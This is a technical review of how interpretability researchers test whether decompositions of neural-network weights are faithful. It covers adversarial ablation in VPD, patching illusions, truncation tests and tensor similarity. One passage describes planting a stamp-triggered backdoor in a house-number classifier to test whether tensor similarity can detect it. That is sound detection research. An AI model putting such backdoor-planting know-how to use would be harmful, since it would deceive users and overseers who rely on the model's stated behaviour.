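Bushnaq and colleagues make ablation part of the decomposition itself. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits 24 weight matrices of their small language model into 38,912 components, about 10,000 of which end up in use. (They call these subcomponents because related ones can be grouped into larger units.) Each component has a read direction, which determines the activations it responds to, and a write direction, which determines what it adds to the matrix's output. Whatever the components don't capture goes into a remainder.

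Training repeats the following steps.

1. A second neural network looks at the language model's activations and gives every component a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. A value of 0 is a prediction that one can remove the component there, wholly or partly, without changing the output. A value of 1 is a prediction that one cannot.
2. The method multiplies each component by a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r, where g is the importance and r is any number from 0 to 1. With g = 1 the mask is always 1 and the component stays. With g = 0 the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and with g = 0.3 anything from 0.3 to 1. The remainder always has importance 0.
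3. The language model runs with the masked weights, and training penalises any difference between its output and the original output.
4. Some values of r are random. An adversary chooses the others, adjusting them step by step to make the output as wrong as possible.
5. Further penalties push the importance values down, so that each position needs few components, and discourage components that are important very often.

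At the end of training, an average position in a text needs 205 components.

The choice of r makes the test demanding. A simpler test would remove all the supposedly unimportant components at once and check that the output stays the same, but components that cancel each other would pass it. In the t = 1 rewriting of the example neuron, the two terms at (1, 1) are about 7.4 and −7.4. Removing both leaves the output at 0, so both would count as unimportant under the simpler test. Removing either one alone shifts the output by about 7.4, so both count as important if the output has to stay the same under every combination of removals.

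Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which each text in the training data has its own component, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text by itself. Each component is marked as important only on its own text, and one last component makes the sum equal the original weights. The reconstruction is perfect when only the important component is on, but this decomposition is a lookup table that one could build without looking inside the model. It fails the stricter test because leaving some of the other components partly on ruins the output.

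The strictness also has a practical purpose, which is to let explanations of single texts combine into an explanation of the model. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second text. If the components unimportant to each text really are harmless in any combination, the two sets together still give the right output on both texts.

The stricter test can rank one exact decomposition above another, which no uniqueness theorem does. At (1, 1), the example neuron's eigenvector terms are 1 and −1, so both are important, whereas the product form has a single term that can be removed entirely. But the product form does better only because the analyst counts a product as one component. An analyst could equally count the whole network as one component and remove nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also require components to be simple, though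 they acknowledge that they have no general measure of simplicity.

### How much robustness is enough

There are too many combinations of masks to try them all, so the strength of the test depends on how well the search finds combinations that change the model's predictions. To evaluate the finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues ran new searches with different numbers of steps. They measured the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original model's, which is zero when the two are identical.

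| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Under the usual definition, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. At 160 steps, the search therefore finds masks that make the model much worse than guessing uniformly, even though it changes only parts that are supposed to be partly or wholly unnecessary.

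Bushnaq and colleagues want better numbers than these but argue against requiring complete robustness. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the circuits not in use on a given input each add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some output, half of them each way. Their contributions sum to zero, but if an adversary removes all the negative ones, the total becomes 5. It seems wrong to conclude from this that the network was using all 1,000 circuits. To make this harder to do, the evaluation forces the adversary to use the same settings for every text in a batch, so it must find flaws that recur across texts.

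They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they propose that the decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform when studying or editing the model, on the inputs those people care about. This is sensible, but it makes a component's importance depend on which ablations someone plans to perform. A component that is unimportant to someone who plans to remove a few parts at a time can be important to someone who wants a guarantee about every combination. They also say it is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single texts to be combined.

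### A six-part explanation that fails

One of Bushnaq and colleagues' case studies suggests that this matters for ordinary questions about a model. Given "The princess lost", the language model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. They kept the components fixed and searched for a small set that would still produce this prediction, using the importance values directly as masks and no adversary.

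The search returned six components: four carry information from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The probability of "her" is 0.895 with only these six switched on, and 0.969 when the other components are partly on at random. The six also work at the same positions in "The lady lost her crown". But when an adversary chose how much of the other components to leave on, the probability fell below 0.0005 after four search steps.

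A second search, with the adversary included, kept 150 components. Under attack, this larger set gives "her" a probability of 0.443, still below the original 0.586. The six components are therefore enough to produce the answer, and they may well be the main pathways, but the model's actual computation involves many others, including some that favour different words and some that suppress those words. The small set's high score should have been a warning, since an accurate account of the model would reproduce its uncertainty. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem is likely to affect much of the research that looks for circuits by masking.

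Plain masking can also make a necessary part look useless. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547. Removing certain layer 1 attention components from the full model lowers this to 0.015. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same components from a reduced set they had found for this prediction, the probability of ">" was still about 1 under plain masking. Under adversarial masking it was 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

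### Ablations with a predicted result

The bracket example also includes an ablation of two components in later layers that seem to favour ">". Removing one lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The lost probability shifts to other closing marks such as ")". This is much more specific evidence than a drop in accuracy, because it suggests that the model still detects that something is open but can no longer identify which kind of bracket it was.

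In contrast, removing one attention component in layer 3 destroys the prediction, while removing all the other components of the same matrix in the reduced set only lowers the probability to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think this component mostly sets the typical size of the activations that later parts receive. If so, the component with the largest effect is not specific to brackets.

Bushnaq and colleagues made their clearest prediction from weights about a component called 1.attn.q:316, which belongs to the query matrix of layer 1, the second of the model's four layers. An attention layer compares a query from each position in the text with keys from that position and earlier ones, and the results determine which positions it takes information from. It does this in several heads in parallel. From the weights, they calculated how strongly component 316 interacts with component 329 of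 the key matrix at different distances. In several heads, the interaction was strong for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. They inferred that the pair makes the model attend to recent tokens.

They then removed query components one at a time over a set of prompts. Removing component 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended there strongly. Removing any other query component made no distinguishable difference. This is good evidence because the prediction came from the weights, before the removals, and specified both a behaviour and the heads involved.

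The other components are not quite fair controls, though, because component 316 has the largest norm in its matrix and is important on 96.7% of tokens. Most of the others act on only a fraction of tokens, so removing them could hardly change an average over all tokens. A random component with the same norm and frequency would have been a better control. Component 316's role may also be broader than attention to recent tokens, since it appears to work with a different key component to direct attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks. Bushnaq and colleagues also subtracted the 316–329 interaction from the attention scores and found that the attention to recent tokens disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores are an exact sum of such interactions, and subtracting a large one must lower them.

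### Editing weights by hand

If a component reads one thing and writes another, it should be possible to rewire it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They found several components in layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced one component's write direction with the direction that makes the model predict "o". The edited model should then complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

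The edit raised the probability of "o" after such characters, as intended, but also changed predictions on other text. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small corrections to the same weight matrix, to produce the same behaviour with few side effects. An adapter trained on 10 examples did better than the hand edit on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, but worse on text in general. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better on both. Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary and say they deliberately chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated components.

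Even a perfect edit of this kind would test only the component's read direction. It would show that this direction picks out emoticons, since otherwise the letter "o" would appear in the wrong places. But the edit discards the original write direction, so its success is no evidence about what the component wrote before the edit. Any other direction that detects emoticons would also have worked, whether or not it came from a decomposition.

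Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, developed a version of parameter decomposition that extracts only the parts a model needs for chosen inputs. They applied it to a 12-layer language model, using two snippets of Python code as the inputs. The model predicts "np" after "import numpy as" and "pd" after "import pandas as". The method returned 248 components, some of which mattered for only one snippet. Removing those components erased that snippet's completion and left the model's behaviour on other text virtually identical.

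They also trained a simpler decomposition on only the two snippets. It reproduced the model's output on those snippets, but removing any component had large side effects on other inputs. Training on two snippets does not constrain what a component does to activations that never occur in them. A decomposition can therefore reproduce the model's output on the inputs it was fitted to even if its components are arbitrary.

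In a better test, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write directions within two pairs of components, with some rescaling, and left the read directions in place. Each pair had one component specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas". As predicted, the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions on most other text were unaffected, including places where it predicts "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. They tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick the best of many attempts.

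Rewiring components provides stronger evidence than the ablations in the same paper. The method trains components so that removing them does no harm on text that doesn't need them, so the small side effects of removal are partly a product of training. It does not train components to be rewirable. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that this is an easy case because it involves short memorised sequences. More diffuse knowledge may not separate into components as cleanly.

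### Effects through a normally inactive pathway

A more general objection to causal tests concerns activation patching, in which a researcher runs a network on two inputs and copies part of its activations from one run into the other. If copying only the part along one direction changes the answer accordingly, that direction seems to carry the relevant information. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that such a patch can instead work through a pathway that is inactive in normal use.

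Patching along a direction can change the output even when the network doesn't normally use that direction, as an invented example shows. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for male names and 1 for female names, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second, but it is 0 for every real input, so neither coordinate helps the network tell the names apart. Suppose we then patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, from a female name with activation (1, 0) into a male name with activation (−1, 0). The two activations differ by √2 along the diagonal, so the patch adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now nonzero, which changes the output. Patching either coordinate alone would not have changed it, so the diagonal looks like the place where the network stores gender. Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported effects of this kind in a real language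 model, GPT-2 small.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it can also include explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how the earlier paper had trained and evaluated its directions, though they credited its examples with moving the field forward. The reply weakens the claim that patching is generally misleading, but the two-coordinate example still shows that an illusion is possible, and checking for one takes little work.

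For a component of a bilinear layer, one can check this by computing v·x on ordinary inputs and seeing whether it varies as much there as it does under the intervention. By this standard, the edge-pixel masks clearly act through a nearly inactive pathway, since they use pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. Their effect is real and useful for finding weaknesses in the classifier, but it is not evidence about how the classifier recognises a normal 3.

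### Mappings that can fit anything

Causal tests often need a mapping between the network's activations and the variables of a simpler algorithm that the network supposedly follows. The researcher changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether both give the same answer. Most researchers use linear mappings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there are no limits on the mapping. They also fitted nonlinear mappings to language models with random weights. These models could not do the task, but the mappings passed the causal test with 100% accuracy.

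If an activation still contains enough information to identify the input, a powerful mapping can recover the input, work out what the algorithm would do, and write back an activation that produces the right answer. The network then passes the test even though the mapping did the computation that the test is meant to find in the network.

The natural reply is to allow only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction relies on an assumption about how networks store information, and that the causal test can't justify that assumption. Components from a unique decomposition also depend on an assumption, the choice of form, but once the form is fixed, nobody can adjust the components to pass the test.

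VPD is more exposed to this problem because, although its components are simple, the network that assigns their importance values is nonlinear and large. Its published dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters, compared with 67 million in the language model under study. Such a network could in principle do much of the computation itself by switching on just the right components for each text, as in the lookup table. However, the adversary may leave any unimportant component partly or fully on, so the network cannot guarantee that any component is off. This rules out the lookup table in theory, but in practice the protection depends on how thoroughly the adversary searches, and training gives it only three steps per batch.

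## Evidence from prediction on held-out inputs

If a few components account for what a network does, they should also do so on new inputs. Researchers check this in three ways that are easy to confuse. A truncation test keeps only some of the components and compares the reduced network with the original on new inputs of the usual kind. A shift test makes the same comparison on unfamiliar inputs, such as images with a stamp in one corner. An interpretation test uses a written description of a component, such as "responds to the top stroke of a 5", to predict when that component will be active.

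The terms of an exact eigendecomposition add up to xᵀQx for every input x, including inputs no one has tested. The same is true of an exact CP decomposition, every rewriting of the example neuron, and the eigendecomposition of random weights. Perfect prediction with all the terms present therefore only confirms the algebra, and a truncation test becomes informative once the analyst leaves terms out.

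### Keeping only the largest components

Pearce and colleagues kept only the top few eigenvectors for each digit in their handwritten-digit classifiers, out of as many as 512 per digit. Accuracy fell by about 0.01%, and models of different sizes behaved similarly. This result is evidence about the trained network, because the eigenvalues of a large random matrix are spread out, so keeping only a few eigenvectors would discard most of the matrix.

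A truncation test identifies a small set of directions that matter together, not the individual units within that set. For example, if a network has 500 inputs and computes only x₁² − x₂², the test can rule out the other 498 inputs but can't distinguish the two eigenvectors from other pairs of directions that give the same output.

The low rank is also partly a result of how the models were trained. Pearce and colleagues report that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks the long tail of small eigenvalues while barely changing the eigenvectors, and they used it for the digit models. (Their account of input noise is inconsistent. The main text links more noise to a lower rank, while an appendix links it to more important eigenvectors.)

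Accuracy is also a weak test, because the correct digit only needs the highest score and even a linear model can classify these digits well. House numbers are harder, and Dooms and colleagues report that a linear model gets only 23% of them right. They used their ODT algorithm to rank the internal dimensions of a three-layer χ-net with about 85% test accuracy. Removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it slightly.

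Even here, a model's behaviour can change while its accuracy stays the same. Two models that are each right on 85% of images could disagree on as many as 30% of them, if they make their mistakes on different images. The loss, which also depends on the model's confidence, unexpectedly dipped in this experiment after Dooms and colleagues had removed about 90% of the dimensions. They are unsure why. One hypothesis is that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations, so that removing part of the tail disrupts the model but removing all of it helps.

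If that is right, truncation makes the network more accurate by removing its use of those spurious correlations. An explanation that omits them would then be wrong about the original network, which did use them, however well it predicts the labels. A truncation test should therefore compare the truncated network's outputs with the original network's outputs as well as with the correct answers.

### When the smaller eigenvalue matters more

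Both truncations rank components by the size of the weights. This can go badly wrong if inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Take

Q = diag(1, 0.5), so that the output is x₁² + 0.5x₂²

and suppose that the average of x₁² over real inputs is 0.01 while the average of x₂² is 1. The component with eigenvalue 1 then contributes 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 to the average output, and the component with eigenvalue 0.5 contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is 50 times as much. Keeping only the larger eigenvalue would discard about 98% of the average output.

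A component's average contribution can also be misleading. If x₂ is always 1 or −1, the second component always adds exactly 0.5, so a constant could replace it. The component would then have a large average contribution but give the network no information about the input.

People who compress language models have met the same problem with ordinary weight matrices. Suppose W′ is a simpler replacement for W, and the columns of X are the activations that enter the layer. As *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) sets out, the error in the layer's output is

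‖WX − W′X‖² = tr((W − W′) C (W − W′)ᵀ), with C = XXᵀ

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix C makes an error in the weights count for more where activations are large. To find the best replacement of a given rank, one chooses a matrix S with SSᵀ = C, truncates the SVD of WS instead of W, and multiplies the result by S⁻¹. This procedure is called whitening. For W = diag(1, 0.5) and the averages above, S = diag(0.1, 1) and WS = diag(0.1, 0.5), so the second component now ranks first.

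The same idea works for an interaction matrix Q. Substituting x = Sz gives xᵀQx = zᵀ(SᵀQS)z. Here SᵀQS = diag(0.01, 0.5), and its diagonal entries are the two average contributions.

In this case whitening changes only the order of the components. When inputs are correlated, it generally changes the components themselves, as a calculation with the example neuron, x₁² − x₂², shows. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have mean zero, equal variances and a correlation of −15/17, or about −0.88. The eigendecomposition of SᵀQS, translated back to the original inputs, then gives

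x₁² − x₂² = (5/4·x₁ + 3/4·x₂)² − (3/4·x₁ + 5/4·x₂)²

This is the earlier rewriting with t = ln 2. The two sums in brackets are uncorrelated on this data, which whitening requires instead of perpendicular directions. Uncorrelated data would give the plain eigenvectors, and every correlation in between would give another pair. Each pair is unique once the dataset is fixed, but the weights are the same in every case. Weighting by data therefore makes the ranking more relevant to behaviour, but it also requires the analyst to choose a dataset.

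In practice, the choice of inputs is often crude. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) points out that compression methods estimate the whitening matrix from one fixed calibration set and then apply the same approximation to every input. *Zero Sum SVD* adds that the size of the error in a layer's output doesn't directly measure its effect on the model's loss, since some output errors may affect the loss much more than others.

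### Agreement over all inputs

One way to avoid choosing a test set is to compare two networks over every possible input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do this for polynomial networks with a score they call tensor similarity, computed from the weights alone. For networks with weight tensors A and B it is

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩_M / (‖A‖_M ‖B‖_M)

This is ordinary cosine similarity except for M, which sets how much each direction in weight space counts. They show that for one choice of M, the inner product ⟨A, B⟩_M equals the average inner product of the two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs, meaning independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For two quadratic functions with a single output, the formula reduces to

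E[(xᵀQx)(xᵀRx)] = 2 tr(QR) + tr(Q) tr(R)

where E stands for the average over inputs.

Applying this to Q = diag(1, 0.5) shows how much the answer depends on the assumed inputs. The table compares Q with each of its two components on standard Gaussian inputs and on Gaussian inputs with the unequal averages used above.

| Component kept | Equal variances | Variances 0.01 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁² | 0.93 | 0.35 |
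| 0.5x₂² | 0.66 | over 0.999 |

The similarity of 0.35 is only slightly above the 1/3 that two squares of independent inputs have under this measure because both are always positive.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the score is exactly 1 only when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input. They conclude that this turns verifying faithfulness into a solved algebraic problem. That holds for faithfulness to the network's function, but every exact decomposition of a network scores 1, so the score can't be used to choose between them. They intended this, because they wanted a score that doesn't change when a mechanism moves from one neuron to several.

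Their backdoor experiment shows the advantage over a test set. They continued training a one-layer bilinear classifier of house numbers on images of which 10% were stamped with a small black diamond and labelled as 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%. To measure how visible the change was, they took the average similarity among checkpoints from the same phase of training and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints from before and after the backdoor.

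| Comparison | Visibility of the change |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

A decomposition that left out the backdoor could pass a truncation test on clean images and still be wrong about every stamped image. Tensor similarity detects the difference without knowledge of the trigger, but it needs an earlier checkpoint for comparison. Examining the output for 9 also requires some reason to suspect that output. The score is an average, so a backdoor that affects few of the weights in a large network might barely lower it, and only a score of exactly 1 rules out a difference.

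Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether a Gaussian average is a good stand-in for real data, using a toy task of finding the position of the second-largest of four numbers. For eight of the nine input distributions they tried, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs. For the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, the correlation was 0.61. The last position was almost never the answer, so the models learnt never to choose it, and many weights stopped affecting the outcome while still counting towards tensor similarity. Text is arguably more like the ninth case, because most sequences of tokens never occur.

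The formula also works for any other input distribution if M contains the right averages. For a bilinear layer, these are averages of products of four inputs, and a layer with 512 inputs has almost 3 billion of them. If the analyst estimates them from a sample, the inner product equals the average agreement on that sample, which the analyst could also measure by running both networks on it.

Researchers disagree about whether unrealistic inputs should count. Some worry that for language models, much of the measured difference would come from behaviour on random strings, which tells us little about how a model handles language. Supporters of the measure welcome this, since a guarantee that covers unusual inputs is stronger, and backdoors are built to be triggered by them. The answer surely depends on the claim, since researchers can ignore random strings when claiming that a component detects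 negation in English, but not when claiming that a network has no hidden trigger.

### Low-rank approximations in language models

Pearce and colleagues tested whether a few eigenvectors could predict the activity of features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a layer's output. For each feature, they computed the interaction matrix Q, kept the top eigenvectors, and correlated Σ_i λ_i (v_i·x)² with the feature's actual activation. They tested three bilinear transformer language models with about 33, 162 and 335 million parameters. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two.

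These are decent results for so few terms, but a correlation of 0.75 means that the approximation explains only about 56% of the variance. More importantly, the correlations include only inputs on which the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues exclude the rest because noise dominates there and the correlations are generally lower. The test therefore measures how well the eigenvectors predict a feature's strength once it is known to be active, and does not penalize false alarms. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, and an approximation is large on all of those and on another 4%. The approximation could correlate perfectly with the feature on the active tokens and still be wrong about four fifths of the tokens it picks out.

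The results also depend on the sparse autoencoder. For one layer of the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
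| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The language model's weights were identical in all five rows, and only the output directions used to compute the eigenvectors changed. The trend could mean that training the autoencoder longer finds directions the layer really uses, which would be encouraging. If so, an autoencoder's usual quality scores are poor evidence that its directions are the right ones, since those scores hardly changed.

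### A circuit for negation

Pearce and colleagues describe in detail one feature, which they acknowledge is cherry-picked, from their smallest model, trained on simple children's stories. The feature becomes active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its strongest inputs are features that signal a negation and features that would otherwise make negative words more likely. Neither kind of input has much effect alone, so the feature behaves like a logical AND of the two.

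Its interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. Two squares can produce an AND because

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

If a stands for the negative sentiment and b for the negation, then a alone raises both squares equally, so they cancel. When a and b are both present, the first square is large and the second is small. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors correlates with the feature's activation at 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature is active.

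The ambiguity in the example neuron also occurs in a trained language model. The eigenvectors mix sentiment and negation, but the same approximation can be written as a product of two weighted sums, whose directions are almost perpendicular here. Both forms give the same correlations, 0.66 and 0.76, so we can't use the correlations to tell which form the network uses.

These correlations also don't test the description in words, since they would be the same if nobody had noticed that the feature has anything to do with negation. Researchers could test the description by writing new sentences and predicting the results before running the model. The feature should be strongly active on "not" in a story where a negative word is likely, and much less active when either the word or the context is missing. The predictions of low activity are important because a description as loose as "responds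 to function words" could also cover most of the active cases. Researchers can use the same approach to score written labels for components in bulk.

Explaining a known result is much easier than predicting one. Pearce and colleagues examined a handwritten 2 that their classifier had mistaken for a 7, and found that its flat top and steep slanted stroke matched the main eigenvector for 7. That explanation is plausible, but they knew the classifier's answer before they looked for its cause. In another case, a badly drawn 5 produced about equal positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8, and the classifier got it right because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 the least. Someone who had interpreted only the top positive eigenvectors could not have predicted this.

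### How much of the model is missing

Bushnaq and colleagues ran a truncation test on a whole language model, using the components from VPD. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on validation text. They then ran the model with only the components, leaving out the remainder, and tried different rules for switching components on and off.

| Components in use | Validation loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
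|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones partly on at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Scaled by importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The components add up to nearly the original weights, so the loss with all of them on is almost automatically close to the original. The useful evidence comes from the other rows, where some components are off.

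The last column shows how much of its training compute the original model had used when its loss matched the reduced model's. A value of 8% means that the reduced model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% of its training compute, even though its loss is only 11% higher than the fully trained original's. Both figures describe the same gap, and they differ so much because language models improve quickly at first and then very slowly. Here, the last 92% of the compute reduced the loss by only 0.31. A gap of that size means that the reduced model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 27% lower than the original does (using the geometric mean).

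The compute measure is useful because it shows that a small rise in loss can matter, since developers pay a great deal for improvements of that size. But a reduced model and an early checkpoint with the same loss can make quite different mistakes, so the measure doesn't show that the components contain only what the model learnt in the first 8% of training.

The share of compute recovered is also hard to compare across models. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units that recovered 10% of the compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's result is seemingly much better, at 8% to 27% for an entire model, but that model is tiny compared with GPT-4. They also caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

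### Good predictions under one set of conditions

Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction "necessary (though not sufficient)" for mechanistic faithfulness, and their comparison with transcoders shows why it isn't sufficient. They trained transcoders to replace all four MLP layers of the same language model at once while keeping its final predictions the same. Each transcoder can receive either clean activations from the original model or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. One can also replace a single layer at a time. A transcoder that had accurately copied its layer's function should do about equally well under all three conditions.

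Bushnaq and colleagues trained separate transcoders for each condition and tested them under the other conditions. The figures are increases in loss over the original model.

| Method | Clean inputs | Inputs with earlier errors | One layer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 | |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | as low as 0.32 | |
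| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | | 0.56–0.99 | 0.13–0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

An increase of 3 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls to about a twentieth of what it was. Yet the transcoders that failed this way scored best in the clean-input column. Cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several later layers, showed the same pattern.

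Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the failure to transcoders trained together learning to compensate for one another. If an early transcoder makes a systematic error, a later one can learn to cancel it, so the final prediction is right even though neither has copied its layer. Joint training does seem to cause most of the failure. Some of it may arise because the transcoders were trained only on clean inputs and then received damaged ones, but the same was true of the transcoders trained one layer at a time, and their loss rose by at most 0.99 when all four were in place.

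The transcoders did well on new text as long as the surrounding conditions matched their training. Changing those conditions showed that they had learnt a different computation from the model's, which more held-out text wouldn't have revealed. The same danger applies to any set of components fitted jointly to a network's output.

VPD's stability under changed conditions is evidence in its favour, although the best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained on. VPD has a structural advantage because its components are parts of the original weights and run through the original nonlinear functions, which leaves less room for a substitute computation. Its training also helped. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the random masks used in training cover situations similar to the test conditions, so the changed conditions were closer to VPD's training than to the transcoders'.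 VPD's predictions did fail under the longer adversarial searches, which were less like its training.

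## Evidence from recurrence across independently trained models

Two networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights usually end up with quite different weights. If a component of one network closely matches a component of the other, the match is unlikely to be an accident, but it may not mean that both networks learnt the same feature.

Recurrence across independently trained models is different from decomposition stability, which means that decomposing the same network again with another seed, size or setting gives the same components. An exact eigendecomposition with distinct eigenvalues is stable because it is unique. But the uniqueness theorem applies to a single matrix, so it doesn't guarantee that the same components will appear in a second network, which has a different matrix.

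Methods that learn their components by training have no such guarantee. Each run starts from a random point and can produce different components, so researchers have to measure stability. Most of the figures below measure stability, and only the comparison of eigenvectors across digit classifiers measures recurrence.

### A common space for comparison

The hidden coordinates of two independently trained networks are not aligned, so the twelfth coordinate of one does not correspond to the twelfth of the other. Comparing hidden directions directly will usually find little similarity, even if one network is a copy of the other with its neurons reordered.

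One solution is to compare components in the input space, which both networks share. The digit classifiers that Pearce and colleagues trained first multiply an image x by an embedding matrix E, so the bilinear layer receives Ex. An eigenvector v of the layer then has the overlap

v·(Ex) = (Eᵀv)·x

with its input, and therefore corresponds to the pixel pattern Eᵀv. Pixel patterns are comparable between any two models, even if one has a wider hidden layer than the other.

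The order of the steps matters, however. Pearce and colleagues eigendecompose Q first and then translate the eigenvectors into pixels. One could also translate the whole interaction matrix first, which gives EᵀQE, and eigendecompose the result. The example neuron, x₁² − x₂², shows that the two can disagree. Suppose one model passes its inputs on unchanged, while the embedding of a second model computes

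z₁ = 5/4·x₁ + 3/4·x₂ and z₂ = 3/4·x₁ + 5/4·x₂

and suppose both models then apply Q = diag(1, −1). This is the earlier rewriting with t = ln 2, so both models compute x₁² − x₂². If the analyst decomposes first, the leading pattern is (1, 0) in the first model and (5/4, 3/4) in the second, with a cosine similarity of 0.86. If the analyst translates first, both interaction matrices are diag(1, −1) and the eigenvectors are identical. Two models with exactly the same function can therefore look like imperfect matches because of the order in which the analyst worked.

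Components in a network's deeper layers are harder to express in terms of pixels or tokens, because several nonlinear steps may separate them from the input. An analyst can instead check whether two components respond to the same inputs, or fit a map from one model's activations to the other's. The map needs to be restricted, because if each model has R linearly independent components, some invertible linear map takes every component of the first model exactly to a component of the second, whatever the components are. Allowing only rotations helps, because rotations preserve the angles between components. Fitting the map to activations alone, without using the components, also helps.

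### Scoring the matches

Once the components share a space, the analyst has to decide which component in one set corresponds to which in the other. The simplest rule lets every component choose its closest counterpart. Averaging the resulting similarities gives the mean max cosine similarity from set A to set B:

MMCS(A → B) = (1/|A|) Σ_a max_b cos(a, b)

where a runs over A, b runs over B, and |A| is the number of components in A. For eigenvectors one uses the absolute value of the cosine, since their sign is arbitrary.

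Several components may have the same closest match, which can hide a mismatch. Suppose A contains (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and B contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both members of A are closest to (1, 0) in B, with similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the average score from A to B is 0.9. The score from B to A is only 0.8, because (0, 1) is closest to (0.8, 0.6), with a similarity of 0.6. One-to-one matching uses each component only once and selects the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. The average similarity of that pairing here is also 0.8.

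The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching seems to matter little in practice for large sets of components. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, prefer one-to-one matching on principle but found that the Hungarian algorithm mostly paired components with their nearest neighbours.

The similarity between components from two models should be compared with a random baseline, which depends on how many dimensions the components effectively occupy and how many candidates each one can be matched with. Two random directions in the 784 dimensions of a 28 × 28 image typically have a cosine of about 0.04, ignoring sign, and the best match among 512 random directions has a cosine of about 0.11. In ten dimensions, that best match rises to about 0.8. A cosine of 0.8 could therefore be overwhelming evidence or no evidence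 at all. Digit images are smooth and mostly blank near the edges, so patterns learnt from them probably occupy far fewer than 784 dimensions, though surely more than ten.

Random directions are also the easiest baseline to beat. Networks trained on the same images with shuffled labels would provide a harder one, because patterns that recur even with shuffled labels must come from the images or the training method, not from the task of recognising digits.

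### Eigenvectors across five training runs

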